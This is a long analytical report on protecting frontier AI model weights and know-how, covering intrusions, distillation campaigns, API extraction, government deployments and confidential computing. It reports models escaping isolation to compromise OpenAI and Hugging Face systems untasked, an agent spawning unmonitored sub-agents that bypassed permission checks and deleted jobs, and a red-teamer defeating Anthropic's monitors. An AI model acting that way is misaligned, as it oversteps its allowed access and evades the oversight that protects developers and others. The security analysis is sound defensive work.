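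Researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, used Anthropic's Claude to break into OpenAI in September 2026, as CBS News reported in *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao (2026) in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*. A company may guard its weights much better than its other systems, so the break-in doesn't show that the researchers could have taken OpenAI's weights. But it suggests that RAND's 2024 descriptions of attackers are becoming outdated, because a small team with a good AI model can now do more in less time.

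Sometimes the intruder is the developer's own model. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI described testing its models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards when the models got around the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure. They also compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had instructed them to target it. A model that can do this is the kind of insider Thiergart wanted developers to guard against, because it works inside the company's network and some copies may have access that no outside hacker has.

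Anthropic uses other AI models to look for such behaviour. According to ai.rud.is, these models check a quarter of the high-impact actions that common coding agents take, but only 0.2% of other internal requests in which a model uses tools. A researcher from METR spent three weeks trying to defeat this monitoring and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

A developer that gives a government agency its own copy of the weights can't assume that the agency will protect them better than the developer does. US officials suspect that hackers with ties to China used AI tools to break into several federal agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use, according to a New York Times report summarised in AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). One of the tools, Artex, can automate attacks on many organisations.

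### What the lack of a known theft shows

Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of model weights up to December 2025, and none of the incidents above is one. This is reassuring only to the extent that the public would learn of a theft. Copying a file leaves the original in place and the model working, so the public would learn of a theft only if the developer noticed the copying or the thief did something that revealed it, and someone then made it public.

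Developers try to detect theft by logging access to the weights, and in 2024 Anthropic planned to plant decoys on its network, including fake weights, to reveal intruders. But failures at Anthropic can go undetected for a long time. From May 2025 to April 2026, its filters against biological misuse were off for all the contract workers who rate its models' answers. These roughly 50,000 workers exchanged about 133 million messages with the models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have caught.

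In another case, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and nobody was monitoring them. The company found out only because one of them deleted many other jobs, and copying a file does no such damage. Neither incident involved the theft of weights, for which Anthropic may well have better monitoring, but in both cases the system that should have raised an alarm was not monitoring the activity.

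Whether the thief would reveal the theft depends on who the thief is. Criminals usually want money, so they have to offer the model for sale or threaten to publish it. A company that sold a service based on stolen weights would risk someone recognising the model. An intelligence service can use the model in secret for years, and has good reason to keep the theft hidden, because the developer would fix the weakness that allowed it.

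A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let p be the probability, before considering the lack of reports, that someone has stolen the weights, and d the probability that the public would have heard about such a theft by now. If there has been no report, the probability of a theft is:

p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d)

Suppose that, before considering the lack of reports, the probability of a theft is 30% for criminals and for states alike. If nine out of ten criminal thefts would become public, the lack of reports reduces the probability of a criminal theft to about 4%. If only one in five state thefts would become public, the probability of a state theft falls only to about 26%. These inputs are made up, and nobody knows the real ones. But the lack of known thefts is much stronger evidence against theft by criminals than against theft by states, and the companies are least prepared for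 attacks by states. The lack of reports isn't evidence of a secret theft either, since there would also be none if every attempt had failed.

### What better protection would cost

The most obvious drawback of higher security is slower research. Rosen says the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more strictly and give fewer employees access to sensitive information. She thinks this could slow the development of new models (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*).

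Researchers on an isolated network can't download new software directly, because someone has to inspect it and bring it in. Stricter checks on suppliers delay the use of new chips and servers, which developers want to use as soon as they arrive. If fewer people can work directly with a model, fewer can investigate when a training run goes wrong. At SL4, these restrictions also have to apply wherever a copy of the weights is kept, so they cost more for a company that runs its models in many data centres.

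If the restrictions reduced research speed by a tenth, a developer would be about five weeks behind after a year. A company only a few months ahead of its rivals might see that as a large part of its lead. But if a foreign state can steal the finished model, the developer's faster research also helps that state, so the lead is worth less than it seems.

Anthropic has accepted one delay of about this length. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted this. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making models more capable. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by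 only two to three days. A pause like this delays progress so little partly because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. Permanent restrictions on how researchers work would restrict that research too.

Some of the delay would come from designing, testing and manufacturing technology that developers don't yet have, such as the tamper-proof hardware module that RAND recommended. SL5 would be an option in 2028 if the work kept to the SL5 Task Force's timetable. Anthropic has started what it calls "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers, but Mowshowitz thought the August report showed only marginal progress towards this and related goals.

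The cost in money is harder to estimate, because much of it would come from lost research time and from equipment that does not exist yet. Ten SL4-level operations, at RAND's estimate of up to $10 million each, would cost a state less than developing a leading model, so even one success in ten attempts would pay off. A developer could therefore justify spending tens of millions of dollars to prevent such a theft, even if it cared only about its own investment.

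AI companies now have secrets worth stealing besides their weights. In the week of the Financial Times story, the NSA warned that leading AI companies had made undisclosed discoveries that pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. Limiting outgoing traffic would not protect these discoveries, because a description of a new attack on encryption might fit on a few pages, and an employee could memorise the main idea. A company would have to extend the restrictions from the computers that hold the weights to its researchers' notes and conversations, where they would slow work the most.

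A company that accepts these costs alone gives its competitors an advantage, while much of the harm from a theft would fall on others. Anthropic's policy reflects this problem. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company includes SL4 in its recommendations for the whole industry, although its own defences fall short of that level. In explaining the policy, Anthropic wrote that some of the strongest safeguards, such as preventing states from misusing its models, would probably be "difficult or impossible" for one company to achieve alone.

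Neuberger would require all the companies to do more, so that none of them falls behind its competitors by acting first. Rosen wants the government to help too, by giving developers classified assessments of the threats they face and access to its security specialists. A company can't plan well against a foreign operation that only its government knows about.

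## What can be copied without stealing the weights?

A rival can copy much of what a closed model does without obtaining its weights. It buys access to the model, saves the answers and trains its own model on them, which the industry calls distillation. Guarding the weights does not prevent this, because the rival needs only the answers, which the developer sells.

### How distillation works

The word "distillation" used to have a narrower meaning. In 2015, researchers used it for training a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model gives to each possible next token, as Nathan Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. Commercial APIs rarely reveal all these probabilities, so rivals mostly work with the output text alone.

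The rival starts with a large set of prompts about a skill it wants, such as fixing software. It sends them to the teacher, stores the answers, and throws out the bad ones, for example by running the code to see whether it works. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, as a model learns from any other text.

The answers are more useful for training if they include the teacher's reasoning. Recent models work through hard problems in many intermediate steps, and a student that trains on these steps can learn the method as well as the result. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, this reasoning is a prime target, and companies typically hide the full version from customers. But a customer can show the model a finished answer and ask it to describe the thinking that might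 have led to it. The description is useful training text even if it doesn't match what the model actually did.

A teacher can also grade the student's attempts or write problems for it to practise on. In both cases the student learns by trial and error, and the teacher does work that the rival would otherwise have to pay people to do.

All of this requires only an account. Limits on outgoing traffic, which slow down the theft of weights, don't help either, because the data leaves as ordinary answers and is far smaller than the weights. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, puts the amount needed to distil the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 at around four billion tokens. At four bytes a token, that is 16 gigabytes, less than a sixtieth of a one-terabyte weights file.

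### What the student learns

R1 is a good test case because its developer, DeepSeek, used it to train several smaller open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 uses 37 billion weights for each token and scored 79.8% on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6%, and the one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the three models scored 71.5%, 62.1% and 33.8% respectively. The conditions favoured copying, since DeepSeek could see all of R1's reasoning.

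Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their makers had in mind and less well elsewhere. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, are often worse than the full-sized ones at recalling facts. A distilled model also can't get all its reasoning ability from the original model's answers. To reason well in many different settings, it typically needs a lot of trial and error of its own, which requires computing power and suitable practice environments.

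Distillation mostly does not copy the teacher's safeguards. The student could learn to refuse dangerous requests if its training data contained refusals, but a rival that wants coding skills has no reason to collect them. The rival also doesn't receive the classifiers and monitoring around the hosted model. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic argued that distilled models are therefore unlikely to keep the protections against uses such as bioweapons development. But the classifiers also limit what a rival can copy, because it can't train on answers they block.

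### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models in breach of its terms. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 700 exchanges per account. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that run large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. The requests often looked harmless. A typical one asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning, and it stood out only because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent tens of thousands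 of variations.

Anthropic said it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

These are Anthropic's own findings about its competitors, and outsiders can't check the account records behind them. Distillation is also hard to tell from ordinary use, because an engineer who writes software with Claude produces many exchanges about coding too. But Toner (2026) noted in testimony to the US Senate that OpenAI and Google had also reported such campaigns by Chinese firms.

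MiniMax appears to have copied far more than DeepSeek. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times the amount needed to distil R1. If DeepSeek's exchanges were as long as MiniMax's, it got only a little over one billion tokens from Claude.

### The September advisory

The US government made its most detailed accusation on 8 September, when the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six companies in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies allege that the companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, and that distillation is the core of how the companies develop models.

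| Company | Alleged period | Some of the American models named | Alleged purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Claude 3.7, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5, Grok 4 | Training R1 and V3 |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-4o, GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Training Kimi K2 and K3, including for coding and mathematics |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet, GPT-5 | Software engineering and customer service in Qwen |
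| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude Opus, Claude Code, Gemini 3 Pro | Reasoning and coding in M2 |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 | Coding and agent tasks in Step 4 |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Reasoning |

The agencies describe a grey market of resellers, known in China as "transfer stations", that get around American companies' regional restrictions and make requests hard to trace. Companies also allegedly buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among developers. If a provider blocks one route, their software automatically switches to another. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

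Some details are questionable. The agencies put GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but neither came out until later that summer or autumn, and R1 had been available since January. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published for anyone to use. The agencies also call DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data, but DeepSeek had never presented it as the full cost. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the figure covered only the final training run, and that DeepSeek's own report excluded earlier research and experiments from it.

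The advisory is also only partly independent evidence, because it repeats the story of MiniMax's 24-hour switch and cites the industry's own disclosures about proxy networks, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The agencies wrote of the Chinese government's role only that it "likely" knew about the campaigns. SecureWorld found no direct evidence in the advisory that the state had directed or coordinated them.

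The agencies recommend three defences. Developers should look for suspicious behaviour, such as new accounts that immediately reach their maximum usage. They should share what they find with other developers, cloud companies and resellers, since each sees only part of a campaign. And they should subtly alter their models' answers to suspected distillers, for example by having the model reason in less depth or take a different but still correct route to the answer.

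The third defence works only if the developer doesn't tell the customer, who would otherwise switch accounts. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* objected that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. A ministry could be wrongly suspected if it gave thousands of officials access on the same day through a contractor's shared connection, because that might look much like a distillation campaign. Sharing information is less risky for customers, but SecureWorld pointed out that the agencies hadn't settled who would organise it or how the law would protect competing companies that took part.

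### The Chinese response

None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), said the accusations had no factual or legal basis. It called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, and accused Washington of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models. It threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies on these grounds.

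American companies do train on Chinese models' answers. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, an essay from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American developer that used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to train its Inkling model. The difference is permission, since Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights while Anthropic refuses to sell to Chinese companies at all. The ministry regards such regional restrictions as an abuse of market power, so the two governments disagree about the rules as well as the facts.

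In July, after American accusations about Kimi K3, the ministry had also pointed out that Chinese companies release their models very soon after the American ones, and that some Chinese models are already ahead in certain abilities. A model trained on another model's answers can indeed surpass it only by learning from something else as well. But the short interval does not rule out distillation, because a company can add the other model's answers late in training. If Anthropic's account of MiniMax is accurate, a company can start collecting those answers within a day of a model's release.

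### Buying other people's conversations

A company that can't get an account, or doesn't want to risk one, can buy conversations that other people have had with the model. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls this an "elusive vector" and contrasts it with direct attacks, which may be simple enough to stop.

Account checks can't catch these purchases because the original customer may be genuine. A programmer uses the model for real work, the developer sees nothing unusual, and the sale happens later, outside the developer's systems. A reseller is even better placed to collect data, since every request and answer passes through its servers and it could keep copies without its customers knowing.

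Altering answers to suspicious accounts doesn't help here either, because the account isn't suspicious. However, the buyer can't choose the questions and doesn't get the hidden reasoning behind the answers. There are no public figures for the size of this trade or how much it has contributed to any model. If government officials' conversations were sold, whatever they had typed in would also leak.

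### Reading weights through the API

Distillation produces an imitation of a model, but researchers have also used an API to work out some of a model's actual weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20.

That layer turns a list of numbers inside the model into a score for each of the tens of thousands of tokens in its vocabulary. The list is shorter than the vocabulary, so only some combinations of scores are possible. By collecting enough scores, the researchers could calculate the length of the list and then the weights of the layer itself, apart from a change of coordinates. They got the scores by combining two API functions, one that let customers make chosen tokens more likely and another that reported probabilities.

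OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI stopped customers from using the two functions together in the way the attack required. The attack never reached the deeper layers, which hold most of a model's abilities. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues still list model extraction as a threat, but a rival today can learn much more from a model's answers.

### Know-how

A rival can also copy the methods behind a model. In their July 2026 RAND report on this subject, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call these methods algorithmic insights, meaning techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. These insights include ways to prepare training data, to improve a model after its main training, and to run it efficiently. Between 2012 and 2023, such advances halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

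A stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds from then on, if the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use it, whereas a stolen weights file works immediately but contains only one model. Someone who obtained the technique for training models on human feedback before it was published would have had no chatbot to run, but could have made all their later models more useful.

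Know-how is harder to contain than weights, mainly because it is small and exists in many places. A developer can keep the weights on a few servers and make them difficult to copy, but a training method may exist in code, slides, chat messages and the heads of everyone who worked on it. The size of the weights also slows down a thief, and know-how lacks this protection because some of the most valuable ideas fit into a few sentences.

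RAND consulted 20 experts and listed 44 ways to obtain this knowledge, most of which also apply to weights. Six apply only to know-how, including drawing information out of employees in conversation, recruiting former employees and looking over someone's shoulder. Amateurs can use some of the 44, such as finding exposed passwords, because these depend on the defender's mistakes rather than the attacker's skill. The experts worried most about people, including staff who accidentally give something away at a conference.

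RAND's five security levels for know-how come on top of those for weights. The main principle is to divide the knowledge so that nobody has all of it:

- At level 1, a developer monitors its most important computers for intruders and tests new models privately.
- At level 2, teams share sensitive research only with colleagues who need it.
- Level 3 adds formal compartments, restrictions on copying from screens, and a ban on personal devices for AI research.
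- At level 4, staff face limits on foreign travel and have to report certain relationships.
- At level 5, nobody works on the most sensitive methods from home or moves between the top compartments, and some staff may have to live on site.

The experts disagreed about whether such restrictions would be worth the drawbacks. Strict compartments prevent researchers from combining ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress. Most experts from intelligence agencies considered shielded rooms and similar physical protections essential, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were necessary.

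Even perfect secrecy would not stop rivals from learning that something is possible. According to Epoch AI, after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other laboratories built their own within months, sometimes with several times less training compute. They could see from the product that the approach worked, which was enough for them to know where to focus their effort.

### How much of a lead remains

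The agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of Chinese AI development rests on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. These show that the companies found distillation worthwhile, but not how good their models would be without it. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a post on the site beren.io, argues that a frontier model's answers give a student model a very good start on reasoning but are far from the main source of Chinese progress. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, mostly for independent laboratories that lack the in-house data of large technology companies.

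Rivals can now also distill from open models. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, points out that the best of these are strong enough to reduce the need for Claude or GPT. Some of the capabilities rivals gain this way may originally have come from closed models, and no developer can withdraw them.

Epoch AI made the most careful attempt to measure how much computing distillation saves. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.AI combined. Epoch guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing, though probably not ten times less. The evidence is patchy. Distilling R1 appeared to reduce the computing needed by several times on the science test but by hundreds of times or more on a mathematics test, so the estimate depends heavily on the test used. Another model, Olmo 3,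 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training data, but distillation was only one of the reasons.

A rough calculation turns these savings into time. If a rival has g times less effective computing than the leader, and the leader's effective computing grows r-fold a year, the rival is behind by:

months = 12 × log(g) ÷ log(r)

By RAND's figures, r is about 15, because better methods contribute a factor of three each year and more computing a factor of five. A tenfold disadvantage then means a delay of about ten months. If distillation makes up for a factor of three, the delay falls to just over five months. It would be about seven months with a factor of two and three months with a factor of five. This assumes that the rival's methods are otherwise as good and its computing grows as fast. The results are close to the UK AI Security Institute's estimate, reported by NDTV,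 that leading Chinese open models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. But better methods or more chips could equally have narrowed the gap.

On these figures, closed weights preserve a lead of months rather than years. A theft would leave the developer with a smaller lead, because the rival would get the complete model at once, including abilities that the classifiers normally block.

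The lead lasts longer if the developer delays the release, because nobody can distil a model they can't use. Ordinary customers had no access to Anthropic's internal Model 2 and, officially, none to Mythos. But a developer can't recover training costs from a model that earns nothing. Selling it only to a few government agencies is a compromise that works only as long as those agencies control who uses their accounts and what happens to the answers.

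## How do governments run closed models, and how does each arrangement change the threat?

Governments run closed models in five main ways. An agency can buy the ordinary commercial service, use a section of a commercial cloud that the government has approved for official data, or use a separate cloud for classified work. It can also install the model on its own air-gapped machines, or put a smaller model on field equipment. Each successive arrangement gives the government more privacy and leaves the developer with less custody of the weights or less operational control.

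| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | Who can see the prompts | Who can update or stop the model | What a thief has to break into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial service | The developer, often on rented servers | The developer, within the limits of its terms | The developer, at any time | The developer's systems or its cloud company's |
| Government-authorised cloud region | The cloud company or the developer | The agency and whoever runs the service | Whoever runs the service | A separate region with fewer users and staff |
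| Classified cloud region | A cloud company or contractor with cleared staff | The agency and some cleared contractors | The contractor, after government security reviews | A classified network, or a person with access to it |
| Air-gapped installation on government machines | The government, physically | The agency | The agency, with new versions from the developer | The building, an insider, or the drives that carry updates |
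| Device in the field | Whoever has the device | The user | The user's unit, when the device is back in reach | The device itself |

Contracts differ, so these are typical cases. In all five, the developer keeps its own copy, so a new installation gives thieves another target.

### What the American authorisations cover

A US agency needs security approval before it puts official data into a cloud service. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) lets a cloud company go through one review that many agencies can rely on. Its three levels, Low, Moderate and High, reflect how much harm a breach of the government's data would do. FedRAMP covers only unclassified data.

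The Defense Department adds its own scale of impact levels (IL):

- IL2 is for public information and other data of low sensitivity.
- IL4 is for controlled unclassified information, such as medical records or export-controlled designs.
- IL5 is for more sensitive unclassified information, including data in national security systems.
- IL6 is for classified information up to Secret.

The department no longer uses levels 1 and 3. Top Secret work falls outside the scale, under separate rules.

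Impact levels describe the data that a customer may put into a service, while RAND's similarly numbered security levels describe the attackers that the weights should withstand. A service approved for IL5 could therefore be far below SL5. Access controls and logs that protect the government's data also help protect a weights file on the same servers. But the approval depends on what the government would lose in a breach, and the loss of the weights is mainly a problem for the supplier.

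### Commercial and government clouds

Even in the ordinary commercial service, the developer rarely has full custody of the weights. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral rent processors in other companies' data centres. The developer controls the software, but the cloud company owns the servers and the cables between them. Someone who plugs a recording device into a server can bypass the developer's software. In an earlier experiment, researchers reconstructed a neural network exactly by recording the traffic between a computer's main processor and its graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

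An agency that uses the commercial service gets the newest models and the quickest fixes, but its questions leave its own network. A defence ministry's questions can reveal what it is planning even if they contain no classified documents.

A government-authorised region reduces this exposure. The cloud company sets aside separate data centres, restricts who may open an account, and limits who may work on the machines. Amazon sells Claude this way in its GovCloud regions. Under its standard terms, Amazon runs the model in accounts that Anthropic cannot enter, and doesn't give Anthropic the customers' prompts. This suits an agency that doesn't want an AI company to read its work, but it means Anthropic has to rely on Amazon or the agency to check the logs for abuse.

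Classified regions run on networks that do not connect to the public internet, and the people who maintain them hold security clearances. In November 2024, Anthropic, Amazon and the defence contractor Palantir announced that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude in Palantir's software, in an environment accredited at IL6 on Amazon's cloud. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, this made Anthropic the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified use.

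Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told the magazine that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent. It sat on top of existing software in a few tightly controlled places and was not connected to anything that could, for example, fire a weapon. This limits the damage if the model makes a mistake or an intruder manipulates it. But a model that summarises intelligence needs access to it, so an intruder who takes over the software around the model may be able to search material that was previously scattered across many systems.

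Three companies and the government share responsibility for such an installation. The developer supplies the weights, the cloud company runs the machines, and the contractor builds the software that officials use. Each has staff whom a foreign intelligence service could try to recruit. The developer keeps some influence while the model stays in a cloud run by the developer's partners, which is one reason OpenAI insisted on cloud-only deployment in its 2026 deal with the military.

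### Machines the government owns

Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud, Google Distributed Cloud, which runs on hardware at the customer's site with no connection to Google or the internet. Google began offering Gemini models there in 2025, and the US government has authorised the system for Secret and Top Secret work. The customer or a contractor can run it. Google can't see the prompts or switch the model off remotely, and has to deliver new versions in a form that the customer can inspect and carry in.

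Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026) reports that in May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos National Laboratory with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, to be installed on the supercomputer Venado. The laboratory's announcement that August did not mention the briefcases.

Hand delivery keeps the weights off any network in transit, and the guards make robbery unlikely. Once the representative leaves, someone could carry the weights out in briefcases, just as they were brought in, so they are only as safe as the laboratory's locks, searches and staff.

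The customer also decides what happens to the machine afterwards. According to Vox, researchers first used o3 on Venado for many kinds of science. In August, the laboratory moved the machine to a secure network for nuclear weapons research. The laboratory said it had always planned the move, and the new network was presumably better protected. The move cut off some research projects that had been using Venado, which is one reason the laboratory planned two more supercomputers, one for weapons research and one for less secret work. Complete isolation is expensive partly because an agency may need a second system for the users who lose access.

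OpenAI kept some say over Venado through its agreement with the laboratories. It said the agreement would include a "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. Both measures depend on the laboratory telling OpenAI what it is doing.

Some of Venado's users work at Lawrence Livermore, about a thousand miles away. If they use the machine from their own desks, the network that protects the weights has to reach at least that far. An attacker might then find it easiest to break in at another laboratory.

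### Devices in the field

An army may want to run a model on a vehicle, a drone or a soldier's computer because the enemy can jam the connection to a data centre. Frontier models are too large for most such equipment, so this arrangement suits small models, perhaps ones the developer has distilled from a larger model.

The enemy may capture the equipment. If each device has a probability q of capture in a year and there are n devices, the probability of losing at least one is:

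1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If 500 field devices each have an independent 1% chance of being captured, the chance that the enemy captures at least one is over 99%. A developer that allows its weights on field devices should therefore expect to lose a copy, and either choose a model whose loss it can accept or make the captured file useless.

*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying the weights to a single device. Many computers and phones contain a small security chip that stores secret keys. If the weights work only with the key in one particular chip, a copy of the file is useless on another machine. This would help if a soldier copied the file onto a memory card, but less if the enemy captured the whole device, which contains the chip.

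*From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security for hosted models, mentions a related system called TransLinkGuard. It stores the weights on a device in scrambled order, and a protected part of the device's processor supplies what is needed to use them for each request. An enemy who copies the ordinary storage gets only the scrambled weights. An enemy who captures the device could still use it as its owner did until someone locked it.

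### What isolation gains and costs

An air gap protects state secrets from the developer, the cloud company and anyone who breaks into either. It also makes remote theft of the weights much harder, because all the users are inside the site and no answers have to leave over a network connection, where a thief could hide stolen data in them.

The attacker's remaining options are to use people or physical objects. In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an American soldier, copied hundreds of thousands of documents from classified networks and took them out on a disc. Around the same time, the Stuxnet computer worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site with no internet connection, apparently after someone carried it in on a removable drive. A one-terabyte weights file is far larger than what Manning copied, but it now fits on a memory card the size of a fingernail.

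The additional copy matters more if the developer's own security is good. If a thief has a yearly chance of q₁ of stealing the developer's copy and q₂ of stealing a ministry's, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one theft succeeds is:

1 − (1 − q₁) × (1 − q₂)

If the developer's risk were 10% and the ministry's 5%, to use made-up figures, the total would be 14.5%, so the ministry's copy would add 4.5 percentage points. If the developer cut its risk to 1%, the total would fall only to about 6%, and most of it would come from the ministry. As a developer improves its own security, it therefore has more reason to care how its customers guard their copies.

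The installation also brings new insiders, such as the agency's system administrators and the contractors who repair its machines. Security clearances may make them harder to bribe than employees who have had only an ordinary background check, but the developer cannot dismiss them or look through their records because they work for the government. If the customer is a foreign government, the developer's threat model has to include the customer itself, since its intelligence service may want to study the model or keep a copy after the contract ends.

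Fixes also take longer on a classified network, because a new version has to pass security reviews first, whereas a developer can update the filters around a hosted model within hours. The technical work is quick, but getting permission to do it is slow. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that swapping one model for another was simple, and the article's subheading puts it at minutes. But Kahn said that software changes at the Pentagon could be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office took months.

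A known flaw is less dangerous on a network that few people can reach, so a delay of some weeks in fixing it may be acceptable. Updating more often adds a different risk, because every update brings outside software across the gap and could include an attacker's code. An agency can reduce that risk by checking the developer's digital signature on each update and testing it on a separate machine first, but these checks leave known flaws unfixed for longer.

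### Mythos and the classified networks

A copy of the weights on a classified network is only as safe as that network. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, told a Senate banking committee hearing on 11 June 2026 that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). He attributed this claim to General Joshua Rudd, the head of the NSA and US Cyber Command. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment.

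An unnamed US official gave Finley (2026) a more limited account. Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had tested the systems together under Project Glasswing, the company's programme for using Mythos to find flaws in important software before attackers do. The model found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but the official said this did not mean that it could exploit them in that time. To exploit a flaw, an attacker still has to write code that uses it, get past other defences and avoid detection.

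The official's account of the test is more plausible than Warner's, because it is more specific and Warner's was secondhand. Where the test started also matters, because a joint exercise can begin inside a network, whereas a foreign hacker first has to get onto one that has no internet connection. But even the official confirmed that highly sensitive systems had flaws that a model could find within hours.

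More than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives, including some from Adobe and Nvidia, signed a letter asking the government to lift its restrictions on Anthropic's latest models. They wrote that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at these tasks". Many said they regularly used other models, including open-source ones, for security checks.

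The signatories wanted the restrictions lifted, so they had a reason to play down how dangerous the model was. But if they are right, the classified networks are at greater risk, because the government could keep a uniquely capable model away from its enemies but not abilities that many models share. The joint test also helps the defenders only if they fix the flaws it found before someone else finds them, and classified networks are slow to change.

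### Protecting weights on someone else's machine

Developers would worry less about such networks if the customer's computers could run the model without letting anyone there copy it. Confidential computing is meant to make this possible. Gekker and colleagues expect it to let developers keep control of closed weights while running models on hardware they do not own, including a customer's servers.

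The processor sets aside a protected area called a trusted execution environment. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes how it works on current Intel and Nvidia chips. The main processor encrypts the area's memory with keys that the rest of the computer never has, so an administrator with full control of the operating system can't read it. The hardware also detects attempts to tamper with the memory. Data stays encrypted as it travels between the main processor and the GPUs, and between GPUs.

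The developer also needs to know which software is running in the protected area, because a program there could copy the weights out. When the software starts, the hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of it and signs the fingerprint with a key that can be traced to the chip's manufacturer, which is called attestation. If someone changes the software, the fingerprint changes too.

A developer could combine these parts to protect a model at a ministry:

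1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the ministry, where it is useless without the key.
2. The ministry starts the approved software in the protected area of its machine.
3. The hardware sends the developer a signed fingerprint of that software.
4. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the version it approved.
5. If they match, the developer sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area, where the software decrypts the weights.

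The approved software should answer questions and offer no way to export the file. It could also include the developer's filters, so the ministry would have to run them to get the key.

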